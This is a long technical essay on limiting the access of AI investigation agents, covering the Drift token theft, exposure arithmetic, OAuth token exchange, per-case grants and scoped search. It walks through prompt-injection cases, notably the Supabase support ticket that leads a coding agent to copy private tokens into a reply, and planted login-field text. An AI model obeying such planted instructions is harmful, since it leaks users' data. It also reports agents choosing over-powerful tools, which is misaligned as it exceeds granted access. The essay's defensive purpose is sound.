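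Salesloft cut off the stolen tokens on August 20. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23, more than ten days after the first login. Support cases contain whatever customers paste into them, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. The thief was probably after such credentials. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat researchers, describes the thief searching the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys.

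Cloudflare used the chatbot to let website visitors contact it. That job does not seem to have required reading the text of every support case, but the token allowed it, and the token's access determined how much data was lost. The thief also stole tokens for Drift's email connection, but each of those worked only for mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift. Larsen and colleagues report that the thief got into a very small number of email accounts and could not have reached any others at the same companies.

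### The Supabase support ticket

In the Drift theft, narrower access would have reduced the damage from a stolen credential. It would also have stopped a hijacking that a team at General Analysis demonstrated in 2025 on a database from Supabase, a database provider for software developers. Willison (2025) explains the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. An attacker posing as a customer files a support ticket containing instructions for a developer's coding agent. When the developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets, it follows those instructions, reads a private table of access tokens, and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read by opening the ticket.

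Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* compares the access of everyone involved. A customer could create a ticket and write messages in it. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables. The agent read tickets as a support worker would, but it connected with a role that could run any command on any table. If it had used the support worker's role, the ticket might have fooled the model just as easily, but the database would have blocked access to the sensitive tables.

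Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that no customer has reported a leak of this kind. It also denies that the connection bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each user may see. The rules stay in force, but they don't apply to the role the agent used, so they didn't limit what it could read.

Supabase had already tried to protect the model by wrapping query results in warnings against following embedded commands and experimenting with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live records of a working business. Developers of investigation agents can't follow that advice because the agents need those records as evidence.

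Willison notes that a read-only connection would have blocked this attack, because the agent had to write to the ticket to deliver the tokens. The agent could still have read the table.

### Calculating the exposure

The size of the loss depends on three quantities:

exposure = min(R, r × T)

R is the number of records the agent's account can reach, r is the rate at which an intruder can read them, and T is the time until someone stops the agent. The intruder has time to read rT records but cannot read more than the account can reach, so the formula takes the smaller of R and rT.

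An invented organization has 20,000 cases of 150 documents each, and its agent's account can open all of them, so R is 3 million. An intruder reads 10 documents per second, and nobody notices for 10 days, about as long as Cloudflare took to notice. In those 864,000 seconds the intruder could read 8.64 million documents, so the exposure is all 3 million. Reading them takes 300,000 seconds, or about 3.5 days.

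Halving the detection time to five days would not reduce the number of documents exposed, because the intruder would still have time to read everything the agent can open. Stopping the intruder after one day would still expose 864,000 documents, and stopping the intruder after one hour would expose 36,000, the contents of 240 cases. Slowing the agent's reading would protect documents from a ten-day intruder only if the rate fell below about 3.5 documents per second. Any reduction in R reduces the loss as long as the intruder has time to read everything. An agent that could open only its current case would expose at most 150 documents, however long the intruder stayed.

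Ten documents per second may be far too low for a stolen credential. Cloudflare has not said how many cases the thief copied, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rate. But if the invented organization's case system allowed an export that finished as quickly as the thief's, r would be nearly 15,000 documents per second, and an alarm that went off after five minutes would be too late. Caps on bulk reading are meant to prevent this.

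An attacker who hijacks a session has little time to read documents. CLUE's investigations take three or four minutes, and at 10 documents per second the attacker could read 2,400 documents in a four-minute session, less than 0.1% of the total. The attacker also receives only what they can make the agent send out, whereas someone with a stolen credential keeps every document they open with it.

Even that small share can do a lot of harm, because some documents are more sensitive than others and the formula gives them all equal weight. An attacker with access to all 3 million can search for informants or witnesses and spend the four minutes on those files. Limiting the account to one case also prevents the attacker from searching the whole collection for them. An organization that holds such files should calculate the exposure of those files separately, with R as the number of sensitive files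 the account can open.

For a real account, R should include everything the credential can open, even if the agent has never opened most of it. The safest figure for r is the fastest export the system permits. T is the hardest to estimate because most organizations have never timed how long it takes to discover a hijacked agent. If nobody can name an alarm that would go off, a reasonable value for T is the time left until the credential expires. If the credential also has no expiry date, the exposure is R.

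## Choosing the identity the agent acts under

How many records an intruder can reach through an agent depends first on whose permissions the agent uses. An organization can give the agent its own account or let it use the permissions of the investigator who asked for help. It can also require both, so that the agent can open a record only if it and the investigator each have permission to read it. Requiring both takes the most work to set up, but it suits investigations best, provided the organization also limits the agent to the case at hand.

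### The agent's own account

When an agent logs in with its own account, the log store or mail system checks only what that account may read, regardless of who asked the question. A junior analyst who can't open HR cases could ask the agent about one and get an answer, which makes the agent a confused deputy even though nobody has attacked it.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent runs on this kind of account. The administrator who sets up the agent chooses which alerts it will handle, and the permissions it needs depend on that choice.

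| Type of alert | Permissions the agent needs | Products whose data it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that employees report | Use Security Copilot, read basic security data, manage alerts, read email metadata, read email content | Defender for Office 365 |
| Cloud alerts | Use Security Copilot, read basic security data, manage alerts | Defender for Cloud |
| Identity alerts, such as password guessing | Use Security Copilot, read basic security data, manage alerts | Defender for Identity and Defender for Cloud Apps |

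A company that uses the agent only for cloud alerts doesn't need to let it read anyone's email, and one setting is enough to prevent that access.

The recommended option is a new identity in Entra, Microsoft's account system. If the administrator chooses it, the setup wizard lists the company's existing roles that include the necessary permissions, or creates a new role. Creating a new role is safer because an existing one may include permissions the agent doesn't need.

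The alternative is to connect an existing user account, which gives the agent all of that account's permissions. Microsoft advises using a dedicated account with the minimum permissions, but that account still has standing access because it can't use Microsoft's tools for time-limited access. The new identity's permissions are easier to keep narrow, but it also has standing access because the setup steps don't tie its role to a particular alert or a time limit.

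Customers who buy an agent from another company may not get this choice. The steps for such agents in Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* have the customer assign an existing user account. If the agent reads data from Microsoft's products, a Global Administrator, who holds one of the most powerful roles in the system, must also approve its permissions.

Microsoft requires the people who monitor the triage agent to have permissions equal to the agent's or higher. Without this rule, someone could learn from the agent's explanations what they aren't allowed to open directly. But the rule also means that if the agent can read email content, everyone who reviews its verdicts needs that permission too, and an intruder could get it by stealing any of their accounts.

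### The investigator's delegated identity

With a delegated identity, the agent acts with the permissions of the person who asked. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that works this way. It answers employees' questions by querying a data platform with more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. Access is "strictly pass-through", so employees can use the agent to query only tables they could already open.

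When an employee lacks access to a table, OpenAI's agent either points this out or switches to another dataset the employee may read. An investigation agent should always point out the missing access, because a verdict based on substitute evidence can look complete. OpenAI's agent also stores corrections in a memory, which is partly personal and partly shared by all users. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they keep restricted information out of the shared part. In an investigation agent, a shared memory could reveal details of a case to people who have no right to open it, even if every query respected their permissions.

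An extension of OAuth, the standard behind the tokens stolen from Drift, gives an agent a delegated identity without giving it the person's password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the procedure, which has the standard number RFC 8693. Suppose an investigator called Dana asks an agent to look into a case:

1. Dana signs in, and the agent receives a token that identifies Dana. This is the subject token.
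2. The agent also has a token that identifies itself, the actor token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server, which issues the organization's tokens. It specifies the service it wants to use and the permissions it wants there.
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that the agent may act for Dana. Dana's token can include a field, "may_act", that names the agent as an approved representative.
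5. The server returns a new token, and the agent presents it to the log store.

The new token contains fields like these:

```
"aud":   "log-store",
"scope": "read",
"sub":   "dana@example.com",
"act":   { "sub": "triage-agent@example.com" }
```

The "sub" field names Dana, the person the agent is working for, and the "act" field names the agent, so the log store can check Dana's permissions and record that the agent did the reading. The token also has an expiry time, which is an hour after issue in the standard's example.

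If the agent sends only Dana's token, the new token names only Dana. The standard calls this impersonation, because the log store can't distinguish the agent from Dana. An organization that wants both names in its records must require the actor token and configure the server to include both parties, since the standard makes this optional.

Under the standard, a request that lists several permissions and several services covers every permission at every service, so an agent that needs email content and case metadata should request a separate token for each. Canceling Dana's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, which may keep working until it expires.

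Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration of token exchange in a security investigation. An analyst signed in with a second factor and directed an agent to examine a server. The agent exchanged tokens, and a gateway opened a temporary connection for that session. The whole process took 37 seconds, and the agent never held a credential it could read. Okta sells the products involved, but the demonstration suggests that delegation need not slow an investigation much.

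### Where delegation falls short

Delegation limits OpenAI's data agent to what one employee may read, which for most employees is probably a small part of the platform. Investigators have much broader access, so an agent acting for an analyst who can read all of an organization's email could read all of it too.

If Dana's job gives access to 12,000 of the invented organization's 20,000 cases, and each case has 150 documents, delegation reduces the number of documents the agent can reach from 3 million to 1.8 million. An intruder who stole a one-hour token and read 10 documents per second could read 36,000 documents with either level of access, so the token's short lifetime would provide all the protection. If the case system allowed an export as fast as the one in the Drift theft, the intruder could copy all 1.8 million documents in about two minutes.

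Delegation also requires a person to be present when the token is created. Okta writes, "The human had to be there for this token to exist." Microsoft's triage agent starts when an alert fires, which may be at night, when no one is there to delegate access.

The ways around this have serious drawbacks. Jones and colleagues allow the server to issue a refresh token, which a program can trade for new access tokens after the person has left. An agent that kept a refresh token for months would have standing access in that person's name, and its searches would appear in the audit log as the work of someone who knew nothing about them.

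The draft standard *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, in which the server sends a notification to someone's phone and waits for approval. This could work for an occasional sensitive request. But CLUE runs about 36 sessions a day, so someone would have to approve investigations at all hours, many of them into false alarms, and would probably soon approve them without looking.

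### Requiring both, within the case

The safest arrangement lets the agent read a record only if it passes three tests:

effective access = agent's ceiling ∩ requester's rights ∩ case scope

The symbol ∩ means that a record must belong to all three sets. The agent's ceiling is the most it may ever read, whoever is asking. The requester's rights cover what that person could open without the agent. The case scope is the set of records the current case permits. A component outside the model determines this set.

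Suppose Dana asks about one of the 150-document cases. Ten of its documents are lawyers' memos, which the organization has placed above the agent's ceiling. Another five are HR records that Dana isn't allowed to open. The agent can read 135 documents for Dana and 140 for a colleague who has access to the HR records.

The case scope accounts for nearly all of the reduction, from 1.8 million documents to 150. The other two limits remove few documents, but important ones. The ceiling protects the lawyers' memos even if planted text hijacks the agent while it is working for someone allowed to read them. The requester's rights prevent Dana from using the agent to read the HR records.

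Okta's demonstration shows why software outside the model should enforce limits on the agent's access. In testing, the model reliably refused to read the server's password file. After a few attempts, however, it agreed to examine a running program's memory, a plausible step in an investigation, and the server's access policy blocked the command.

A builder who gives the agent both its own account and Dana's token can accidentally let it open every record that either the agent or Dana may read, instead of only those that both may read. If the log store refuses one credential, the agent can try the other. To prevent this, the agent's own login should give it no access to records while it works for someone else. Surapani and colleagues recommend separating a "bootstrap identity", which only proves which agent is running, from the authority to act, which the system issues after checking the user,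 the policy and the particular request.

The log store has to look up the permissions of both parties named in a token and refuse access if either lacks them, because the token doesn't enforce the intersection by itself. Kasselman and colleagues' draft requires services to take both identities into account, but an organization should confirm that its own systems do so. The investigation case is harder to put into a token, because ordinary OAuth permissions are as broad as "files.read". Surapani and colleagues point out that such a label doesn't identify the relevant documents or the purpose of reading them.

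Agents that hand work to other agents can also widen access by accident. When a coordinating agent passes a task to a helper, the helper's token can list both agents, but Jones and colleagues tell services to base access decisions only on the agent currently acting and to treat earlier ones as history. A helper with a higher ceiling than the coordinator could therefore read records that the coordinator may not. Each helper's ceiling should be no higher than the coordinator's.

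### When nobody asked

An investigation that starts from an alert has no requester, so only the agent's ceiling and the case scope remain. Removing a limit can only keep access the same or increase it. Without some adjustment, the agent could read more when it works alone than when Dana is there to notice a mistake. The organization should compensate with a lower ceiling for unattended work, set separately for each type of alert, much as Microsoft sets permissions:

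effective access = ceiling for this type of alert ∩ case scope

When no person has asked for a search, it is better for the log to record that the agent acted on its own than to name a person as the requester. The employee who reported a phishing email can open only their own mailbox, and the agent has to find out who else received the message. The analyst on duty has enough access, but probably so much that also limiting the agent to the analyst's permissions would hardly matter, and the log would wrongly record that the analyst had asked for the search. If an analyst later takes over the case, the agent can exchange tokens and continue on that analyst's behalf, with the higher access limit for supervised work.

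When an agent works unattended, Kasselman and colleagues have it prove its identity with a short-lived credential and obtain an access token in its own name. They call permanent API keys an "antipattern", partly because the keys are hard to replace. They also forbid giving the model any credentials, because planted text could cause it to reveal them.

Least privilege requires each agent to have its own identity, but companies that run many agents often give them all the same credential. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, says this happens because the person who creates an agent for a team or project usually can't issue credentials for the systems it will read. With a shared credential, every agent has whatever access any of them needs, and the log can't show which agent read a record.

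Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes that the platform running the agents sign a statement for each agent, giving its permanent identifier and details such as its team and role. An administrator decides once to trust the platform and specifies which permissions go with which details. The statement in Carleton's example expires after five minutes. The proposal is an exploratory draft with many sections unwritten, so nobody can rely on it yet. A company can still avoid the problem by giving its phishing, fraud and leak agents separate accounts.

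### Standards still in progress

Token exchange is an established standard, but the rules for using it with agents are not settled. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own version in 2026. The draft mostly combines existing standards, so an organization that follows it won't have to wait for new protocols.

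There is no settled way to log both Dana's name and the agent's. Jones and colleagues put the agent's name in the "act" field, while Kasselman and colleagues put it in the field that identifies the software making the request. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom, and proposes one. Until vendors agree, a log store might ignore the field containing the agent's name and treat the request as Dana's own, so buyers should ask which field each product reads.

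*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals that go further, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A vendor that promises "AAuth support" should therefore specify which one it means.

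NIST has not yet settled the choice either. In a February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to tie an agent's identity to a human's and how to handle delegated authority. They also asked how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, since the combination can be more sensitive than its parts. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of those comments but no practice guide yet.

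## Granting access case by case

Identity standards determine whose permissions an agent uses, but not which records a case needs. In the invented organization, the case scope accounted for nearly all of the narrowing, from 1.8 million documents to 150. An access broker, a program outside the model, sets that scope by deciding what a case permits, then issues credentials for the case. Each credential carries a per-case grant, which is short-lived read access limited to what one case needs.

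### From opening to closure

Suppose an employee reports an email as phishing. The mail system opens case 4821 and records its type, subjects and time window. The agent isn't involved in this step and hasn't yet read the email, so nothing in the email can influence what the grant will cover. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same order to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, sets the maximum authority for the whole task before any file contents or tool output are available, and helper agents can only receive authority within that limit.

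The broker looks up the case type in a table that someone wrote in advance:

| Case type | Data the grant opens | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported email | The message, delivery records, sign-in logs | The message, its sender and its recipients |
| Password guessing | Sign-in logs, logs of the attacked server | The targeted account and the source address |
| Leaked document | The document's access log | The document |

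A leak case starts without a suspect, so the agent gets access only to records about the leaked document. It can list who opened the document but can't read those people's messages.

A fixed table is crude, but people can review it before any case opens. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a more flexible design, in which a classifier predicts what each task needs within the limits of a role. But nobody can review those predictions in advance, and a wrong one could leave a case without records it needs.

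The agent then asks the broker for a credential, supplying only the case number. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a similar exchange. A task token identifies the agent and whoever started the work, and the agent's software trades it for short-lived credentials that each cover one resource and action. The agent shouldn't choose its credentials' scope itself. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often picked a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure.

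The mail system or log store must check the credential at every read, because the agent's own software can't be relied on to do it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent may call but don't, by default, authorize each call. An agent allowed to use a document-fetching tool could therefore request any document. The grant ends when the case closes or after an hour, whichever comes first.

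### One rule and two ways to enforce it

The broker's rule for a reported email could look like this:

```
when the mail system opens a case of type "reported email":
    people = the reporter and everyone who received the message
    window = from 24 hours before delivery until the grant ends
    allow reading:
        case documents   where case number = this case
        email content    where message = the reported message
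        delivery records where sender = the reported sender, in window
        sign-in logs     where user is one of people, in window
    refuse everything else
    end when the case closes, or after 1 hour
```

The agent's ceiling and the requester's rights still apply, so the rule can only narrow what they allow.

For files stored with AWS, the broker can enforce the line about case documents with a session policy, a short list of permissions attached to a temporary credential. The broker requests a credential for a role that can read every case folder and attaches a policy with these lines:

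```
"Effect":   "Allow",
"Action":   "s3:GetObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::case-files/4821/*"
```

The credential then works only for what both the role and the session policy permit, which here means the files in one folder. Session policies have a length limit, so keeping each case's files in one folder is easier than listing 150 documents. Only the broker should be able to request the role, because an agent that could request it directly could leave out the session policy.

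AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends session policies for all agent credentials, with sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. It also recommends a permission boundary, which caps what a role can do even if someone later loosens its other policies. AWS warns against adding permissions whenever an agent reports an access error, since nobody goes back to remove them.

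In a database, row-level security can do the same job. This is a version for PostgreSQL, a widely used database:

```
CREATE POLICY one_case ON documents FOR SELECT
USING (case_id IN (
    SELECT g.case_id FROM live_grants g
    WHERE g.login = current_user
      AND clock_timestamp() < g.expires));
```

The broker creates a temporary login for each grant and records it in the live_grants table with the case number and expiry time. If the agent asks for every document in the database, it receives only the 150 that belong to its case. When the case closes, the broker deletes the entry and the next query returns nothing.

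The agent must not be able to edit live_grants. A common shortcut is to keep the case number in a session setting instead, but an agent that writes its own queries could change that setting with one command. The agent must also log in with a role that the policy covers, unlike the role in the Supabase demonstration.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested whether such limits hold after planted text has fooled a model. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Hagverdiyev saved each request a model made after reading the planted text, then submitted it unchanged with a broad token and under three task-limited arrangements. Harmful requests went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions with the broad token, depending on the model, and in none under the task-limited arrangements.

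Any check that worked would have scored zero here, because Hagverdiyev wrote each task's limits by hand and counted a request as harmful only if it fell outside them. The result shows that software can enforce a correct limit even when the model has been fooled. It doesn't show that a broker can work out the correct limit. The checks were also fast. The slowest arrangement, which consulted a separate policy program, typically took 14 to 24 milliseconds per request, compared with about 2 for the broad token.

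One arrangement tied a token to a private key, so a thief who had only the token couldn't use it. An organization should tie per-case credentials to keys in the same way where its systems allow it, although this won't stop an attacker who controls the agent's host and can use the key there.

### Raw logs have no case number

The folder and the database column work because someone has filed each document under a case. Logs are harder to divide up because the system writes each record before anyone knows it will be relevant to a case. A sign-in record contains a user, a device, a network address and a time, so the broker has to translate the case into people, devices and times.

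The translation can easily go wrong. The same employee may appear as a name in one log and a number in another. Networks also reassign addresses, so an address that belonged to Dana's laptop at nine o'clock may belong to a colleague's by noon. Unless the broker can look up who held an address at a given time, the grant will open the colleague's records and miss some of Dana's.

Shared machines make it hard to keep a grant small. Suppose the invented organization has 5,000 employees and keeps logs for 90 days. If employees generate similar numbers of records, a grant for five people over three days covers one record in 30,000. But if the case also involves the mail server, and the grant gives access to all of that server's logs for three days, the agent can read one in 30 of the server's records, including records about all 5,000 employees.

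Having the broker open only the server records that name a subject of the case works for an inquiry into an employee, but it would hide an intruder using an account nobody suspects yet. In the error2.aspx investigation, the trail ran through web requests and programs rather than employees' accounts. An agent with access limited by person would have lost the trail, while one with access limited by device could have followed it as long as it stayed on the machines the grant covered. Access should therefore be limited mainly by device and time in cases about attacks on servers, and mainly by person and time in cases about employees.

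The time window can be fairly generous. Doubling it for the five employees raises the share only to one record in 15,000, and a window that is too short can cut off evidence. It is better to limit access to shared machines. Even a generous grant will sometimes be too narrow, so the agent needs a way to ask for more access.

Some log products can grant access only to a whole category of logs. With these products, the organization can put a small program between the agent and the log store to add the case's limits to every query. Eilertsen and colleagues' experimental agent used a simple version that enforced a time window. The agent must have no other route to the log store, or it could bypass the program.

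### Systems that already limit people this way

Lawyers have worked under per-case access for years. In document-review software such as Relativity, an administrator creates a workspace for each lawsuit, loads the documents collected for it, and adds the people who will review them. Even a senior lawyer can't search a workspace without being added to it. A document-review agent can be added in the same way, and the documents are already sorted by case. Per-case access protects less when a case is large, though. A single grant to a workspace that holds several departments' email could expose hundreds of thousands of messages.

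Police and intelligence platforms more often organize access by purpose. Palantir, which sells such platforms, offers purpose-based access control. A user applies to join a defined purpose, such as a particular investigation, and someone responsible for the data approves or refuses. Approval gives the user access to the datasets attached to that purpose. This suits raw data better than a workspace does, because the same record can serve several purposes without anyone copying it for each one.

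In a weaker version, the user types a reason before each search, and the system records it without checking it. This can deter a person, who may have to defend the reason to an auditor. It does little to restrain an agent, because a language model can write a plausible reason for any search, including a search that an attacker planted. An agent's purpose should come from a case record that the agent can't create or edit.

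### Deriving the scope automatically

Someone has to write and maintain the broker's table. Researchers have tried to replace that work with software that derives each task's scope, and their systems work best when the task is clear from the start.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already define. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers every call in it. The user approves any permission the agent doesn't yet hold. This added 1% to 6% to the running time. When the researchers gave the solver's task to language models, the best commercial ones found the minimum only 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. Using the solver, the researchers also found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector had requested permissions covering 50 operations when its features needed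 32.

MiniScope can't produce a grant narrower than the service's own permissions. If the service's narrowest permission for reading email covers all email, so does the smallest possible grant. The plan also comes from the agent, so a hijacked agent can plan to read more than it needs, and the user may approve it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set of permissions is unique. For example, an agent might be able to do its job with either the headers of everyone's email or the full mailboxes of one department. Neither includes the other, so a person has to decide which would do less harm.

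Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls which tools an agent can call and what each call contains, so a rule could limit a search to case 4821. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the work proceeds. A logic solver then determines whether each change narrows or expands the agent's access. Changes that narrow access take effect automatically, while those that expand it require approval. A broker could use the same test, but the test can't correct initial rules that the model made too broad.

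PAuth has each service determine what the task requires. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob $100. An ordinary OAuth permission would let the agent transfer any amount to anyone. Under PAuth, the bank's own language model translates the task into the exact call the bank should receive, and ordinary code refuses any other call. If an amount depends on data from another service, that service signs the data so the agent can't alter it.

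In tests, PAuth blocked all 634 calls that departed from the user's task. It let all 100 legitimate tasks run without interruption when the researchers had spelled out every detail, but only 71 of them as originally worded. The other 29 left something for the agent to find out, such as which channels a new colleague should join. Investigations nearly always leave something to find out. The alert "Suspicious behaviour" doesn't specify any record to read, so PAuth would have to ask a person about almost everything.

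*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the agent's tools at every step, so it doesn't need such a precise task. It sorts tools into low-risk and high-risk. While the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it can use all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it sees just the tools in those calls, and a second model checks whether each call fits the task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks with planted instructions, the attack success rate fell from 24.3% to 2.3%. The agent also completed slightly more of its tasks, but took about 1.85 times as long.

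AgenTRIM labels read-only tools low-risk by default, which is wrong for an agent whose main danger is what it reads. Most of the attacks that still worked against AgenTRIM asked the agent to visit a web page, which counts as reading. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that reading medical or confidential records can be high-risk and suggest relabeling those tools. But when they labeled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks, and nearly all of an investigation agent's tools would need that label.

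Another approach is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrustworthy. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends this, along with giving each step only the tool it needs, so that planted text can't add a step. An investigator can seldom plan that far ahead. The broker's table is a looser version of this approach, since it fixes which records the agent may read but lets the agent choose the order. For now, a table that people have reviewed is the safer basis for a grant, and these systems are more useful for narrowing access further.

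### What an attacker could still reach

The invented organization opens 36 cases a day, and each receives a one-hour grant covering its 150 documents. The number of documents within reach now depends on what the attacker controls:

| What the attacker controls | Documents within reach | Share of the 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| One hijacked session | 150 | 0.005% |
| The agent's host, for 10 days | 54,000 | 1.8% |
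| The access broker | 3,000,000 | 100% |

An attacker on the host can read each case as the agent works on it. At 36 cases a day and 150 documents per case, that comes to 54,000 documents in 10 days. Catching the attacker after five days would halve the loss to 27,000, whereas with the broad account it wouldn't have reduced the loss at all. Shorter grants help against someone who copies the credentials once and leaves. With 36 one-hour grants a day, an average of 1.5 are active at any moment, so that thief would get about 225 documents. Shorter grants wouldn't help against an attacker who stays on the host, because reading a case takes only 15 seconds at 10 documents per second.

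The total of 54,000 excludes raw logs and holds only if every case closes within its hour. If 100 older cases were still open and the broker renewed their grants on request, the attacker could read another 15,000 documents. The attacker would also get the cases now under investigation, where secrecy tends to matter most. Each of these reads would pass the data store's check because it belongs to a valid grant. Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit what an agent accumulates across many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

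An attacker who takes over the broker can grant access to every case, which restores the full exposure. The broker is easier to defend than the agent because it needs no language model and never reads emails or log entries. It should run on a separate host and accept little more than a case number from the agent. If a different team controls the permission boundary, the lawyers' memos stay out of reach even when an attacker controls the broker.

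### How the grants can fail

An agent that can open its own cases can give itself access to anything. In the invented organization, a hijacked agent could open one case after another and read all 3 million documents in about 3.5 days, as fast as with the broad account. The broker should accept new cases only from the alert system or a signed-in investigator. An agent that finds a lead can suggest a new case but shouldn't be able to create one. Some agents can edit alerts, so the broker should copy the subjects when the case opens and ignore the agent's later changes.

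Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, turn this into a general rule. The facts that authorize an action must come from trusted steps, such as a user's confirmation or a system check, and never from text the agent retrieves. In their tests, the rule kept planted text from triggering high-risk tools, but the protection failed when they let planted text forge an authorizing fact.

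An outsider may be able to get around that rule without touching the agent, by triggering an alert that names a chosen target. Anyone who can reach a login page can enter an executive's name and guess passwords until an alert fires, and a broker that copies the name from the alert will give the agent access to the executive's records. The attacker can also type instructions into a login field, and the agent will read them while it has that access. The pseudocode rule has a similar flaw, because a phisher who emails all 5,000 employees makes them all recipients, which gives the agent access to everyone's sign-in logs.

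The table of case types limits the damage from a false alert. A password-guessing case needs sign-in logs but not the target's email, so a false alert of that type shouldn't give the agent access to the mailbox. The broker can also cap the number of people in a grant and require human approval for especially sensitive subjects, such as informants. These precautions will delay some real investigations, since attackers do target executives and email whole companies.

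Finally, a grant can remain valid after its case is closed. If an investigation takes four minutes, as CLUE's do, a one-hour credential remains valid for another 56 minutes. *CreepScope* (2026) notes that a system can authorize each action correctly and still leave access open after the agent has finished with it. OpenAI warns that stopping a task might not cancel a token that another service already holds.

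With the database rule, the broker can delete the grant as soon as the case closes. An AWS session policy has no link to the case, so the credential normally works until it expires, and the shortest session AWS allows is 15 minutes. Grants still need to expire, because some cases stay open long after anyone has stopped working on them. The broker should renew a grant only if the case is open and an investigator or a new alert has restarted the work. If the agent could renew a grant just by asking, it would have standing access to that case.

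## Filtering what search returns, within a case and across cases

A per-case grant determines which records an agent may read. But the agent finds most of those records by searching, and an ordinary search engine ranks records by how well they match the question, regardless of who is asking. Scoped retrieval is search that returns only the records the current grant covers. Within one case, the agent need not miss any evidence if the filter runs at the right moment. Across cases, it can miss a lot, because the link an investigator needs may be in a file the agent can't open.

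### From indexing to answer

Most agents search documents by meaning. An indexing program splits each document into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The search engine also turns the agent's question into a vector and finds the passages with the closest vectors. The model then answers from those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

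A passage can closely match a question in meaning even if the user isn't allowed to read it. The passages closest to "Who clicked the invoice link?" may well come from another phishing case. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured this problem with 300 invented documents, split equally among finance, engineering and legal departments. When a user in one department asked about another's documents, unfiltered search returned at least one forbidden passage 98% to 100% of the time, while search with a permission filter never did. The filter also kept out forbidden passages in all 90 trials in which the question contained an injected instruction, such as a claim to be someone else. Without the filter, 62% to 80% of those trials returned forbidden passages.

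For case 4821, the reported phishing email, scoped retrieval could work like this:

1. When the indexing program stores a passage, it stores the case number alongside the text and the vector.
2. The agent sends its question to a search service, together with the credential it got from the access broker.
3. The service takes the case number from the credential, and never from the question, and adds it to the search as a filter.
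4. The search engine returns the closest passages with that case number.
5. The service checks those passages against the broker's current list of grants and passes them to the model.

An example from Microsoft (2026) stores the permitted users and groups with each passage instead. That works for an office's shared files, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when permissions change, someone has to update every affected passage. Case numbers rarely change. If Dana leaves the case, the broker removes one grant and the index stays as it is.

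Search results should be filtered outside the model, even when the model is capable. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether workplace agents check authorization, every model handled 97.2% to 100% of the restricted tasks correctly when given a checklist of what to check. Without the checklist, the models tended not to notice that a read was restricted until after they had made it.

### Filtering before or after ranking

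The service can remove forbidden passages before or after the search engine ranks them. Filtering after ranking works badly for an investigation agent, although OpenFGA's *RAG authorization*, a guide from an open-source permissions project, calls it the most common approach and says it works well when a search returns a manageable number of candidates.

Suppose the invented organization stores each of its 3 million documents as a single passage, and the agent is searching for the five passages in case 4821 that best answer its question. If the filter runs after the search, the engine picks the 100 closest passages from all 3 million, and the service discards those from other cases. Case 4821 has 150 documents, or one in 20,000. If they were no closer to the question than other documents, the 100 candidates would include 0.005 of them on average, and the agent would nearly always get nothing.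 The case's documents are probably closer than average, but so are those of every other phishing case. If the filter runs before the search, the engine compares the question with only the case's 150 documents and returns the best five.

An empty result is dangerous here because it looks like an absence of evidence. Arceo and Narsing saw the same drop when they filtered results after searching. In a collection of 100 passages, search found all five of the best permitted passages. It found 10% of them with 1,000 passages and 0.2% with 50,000.

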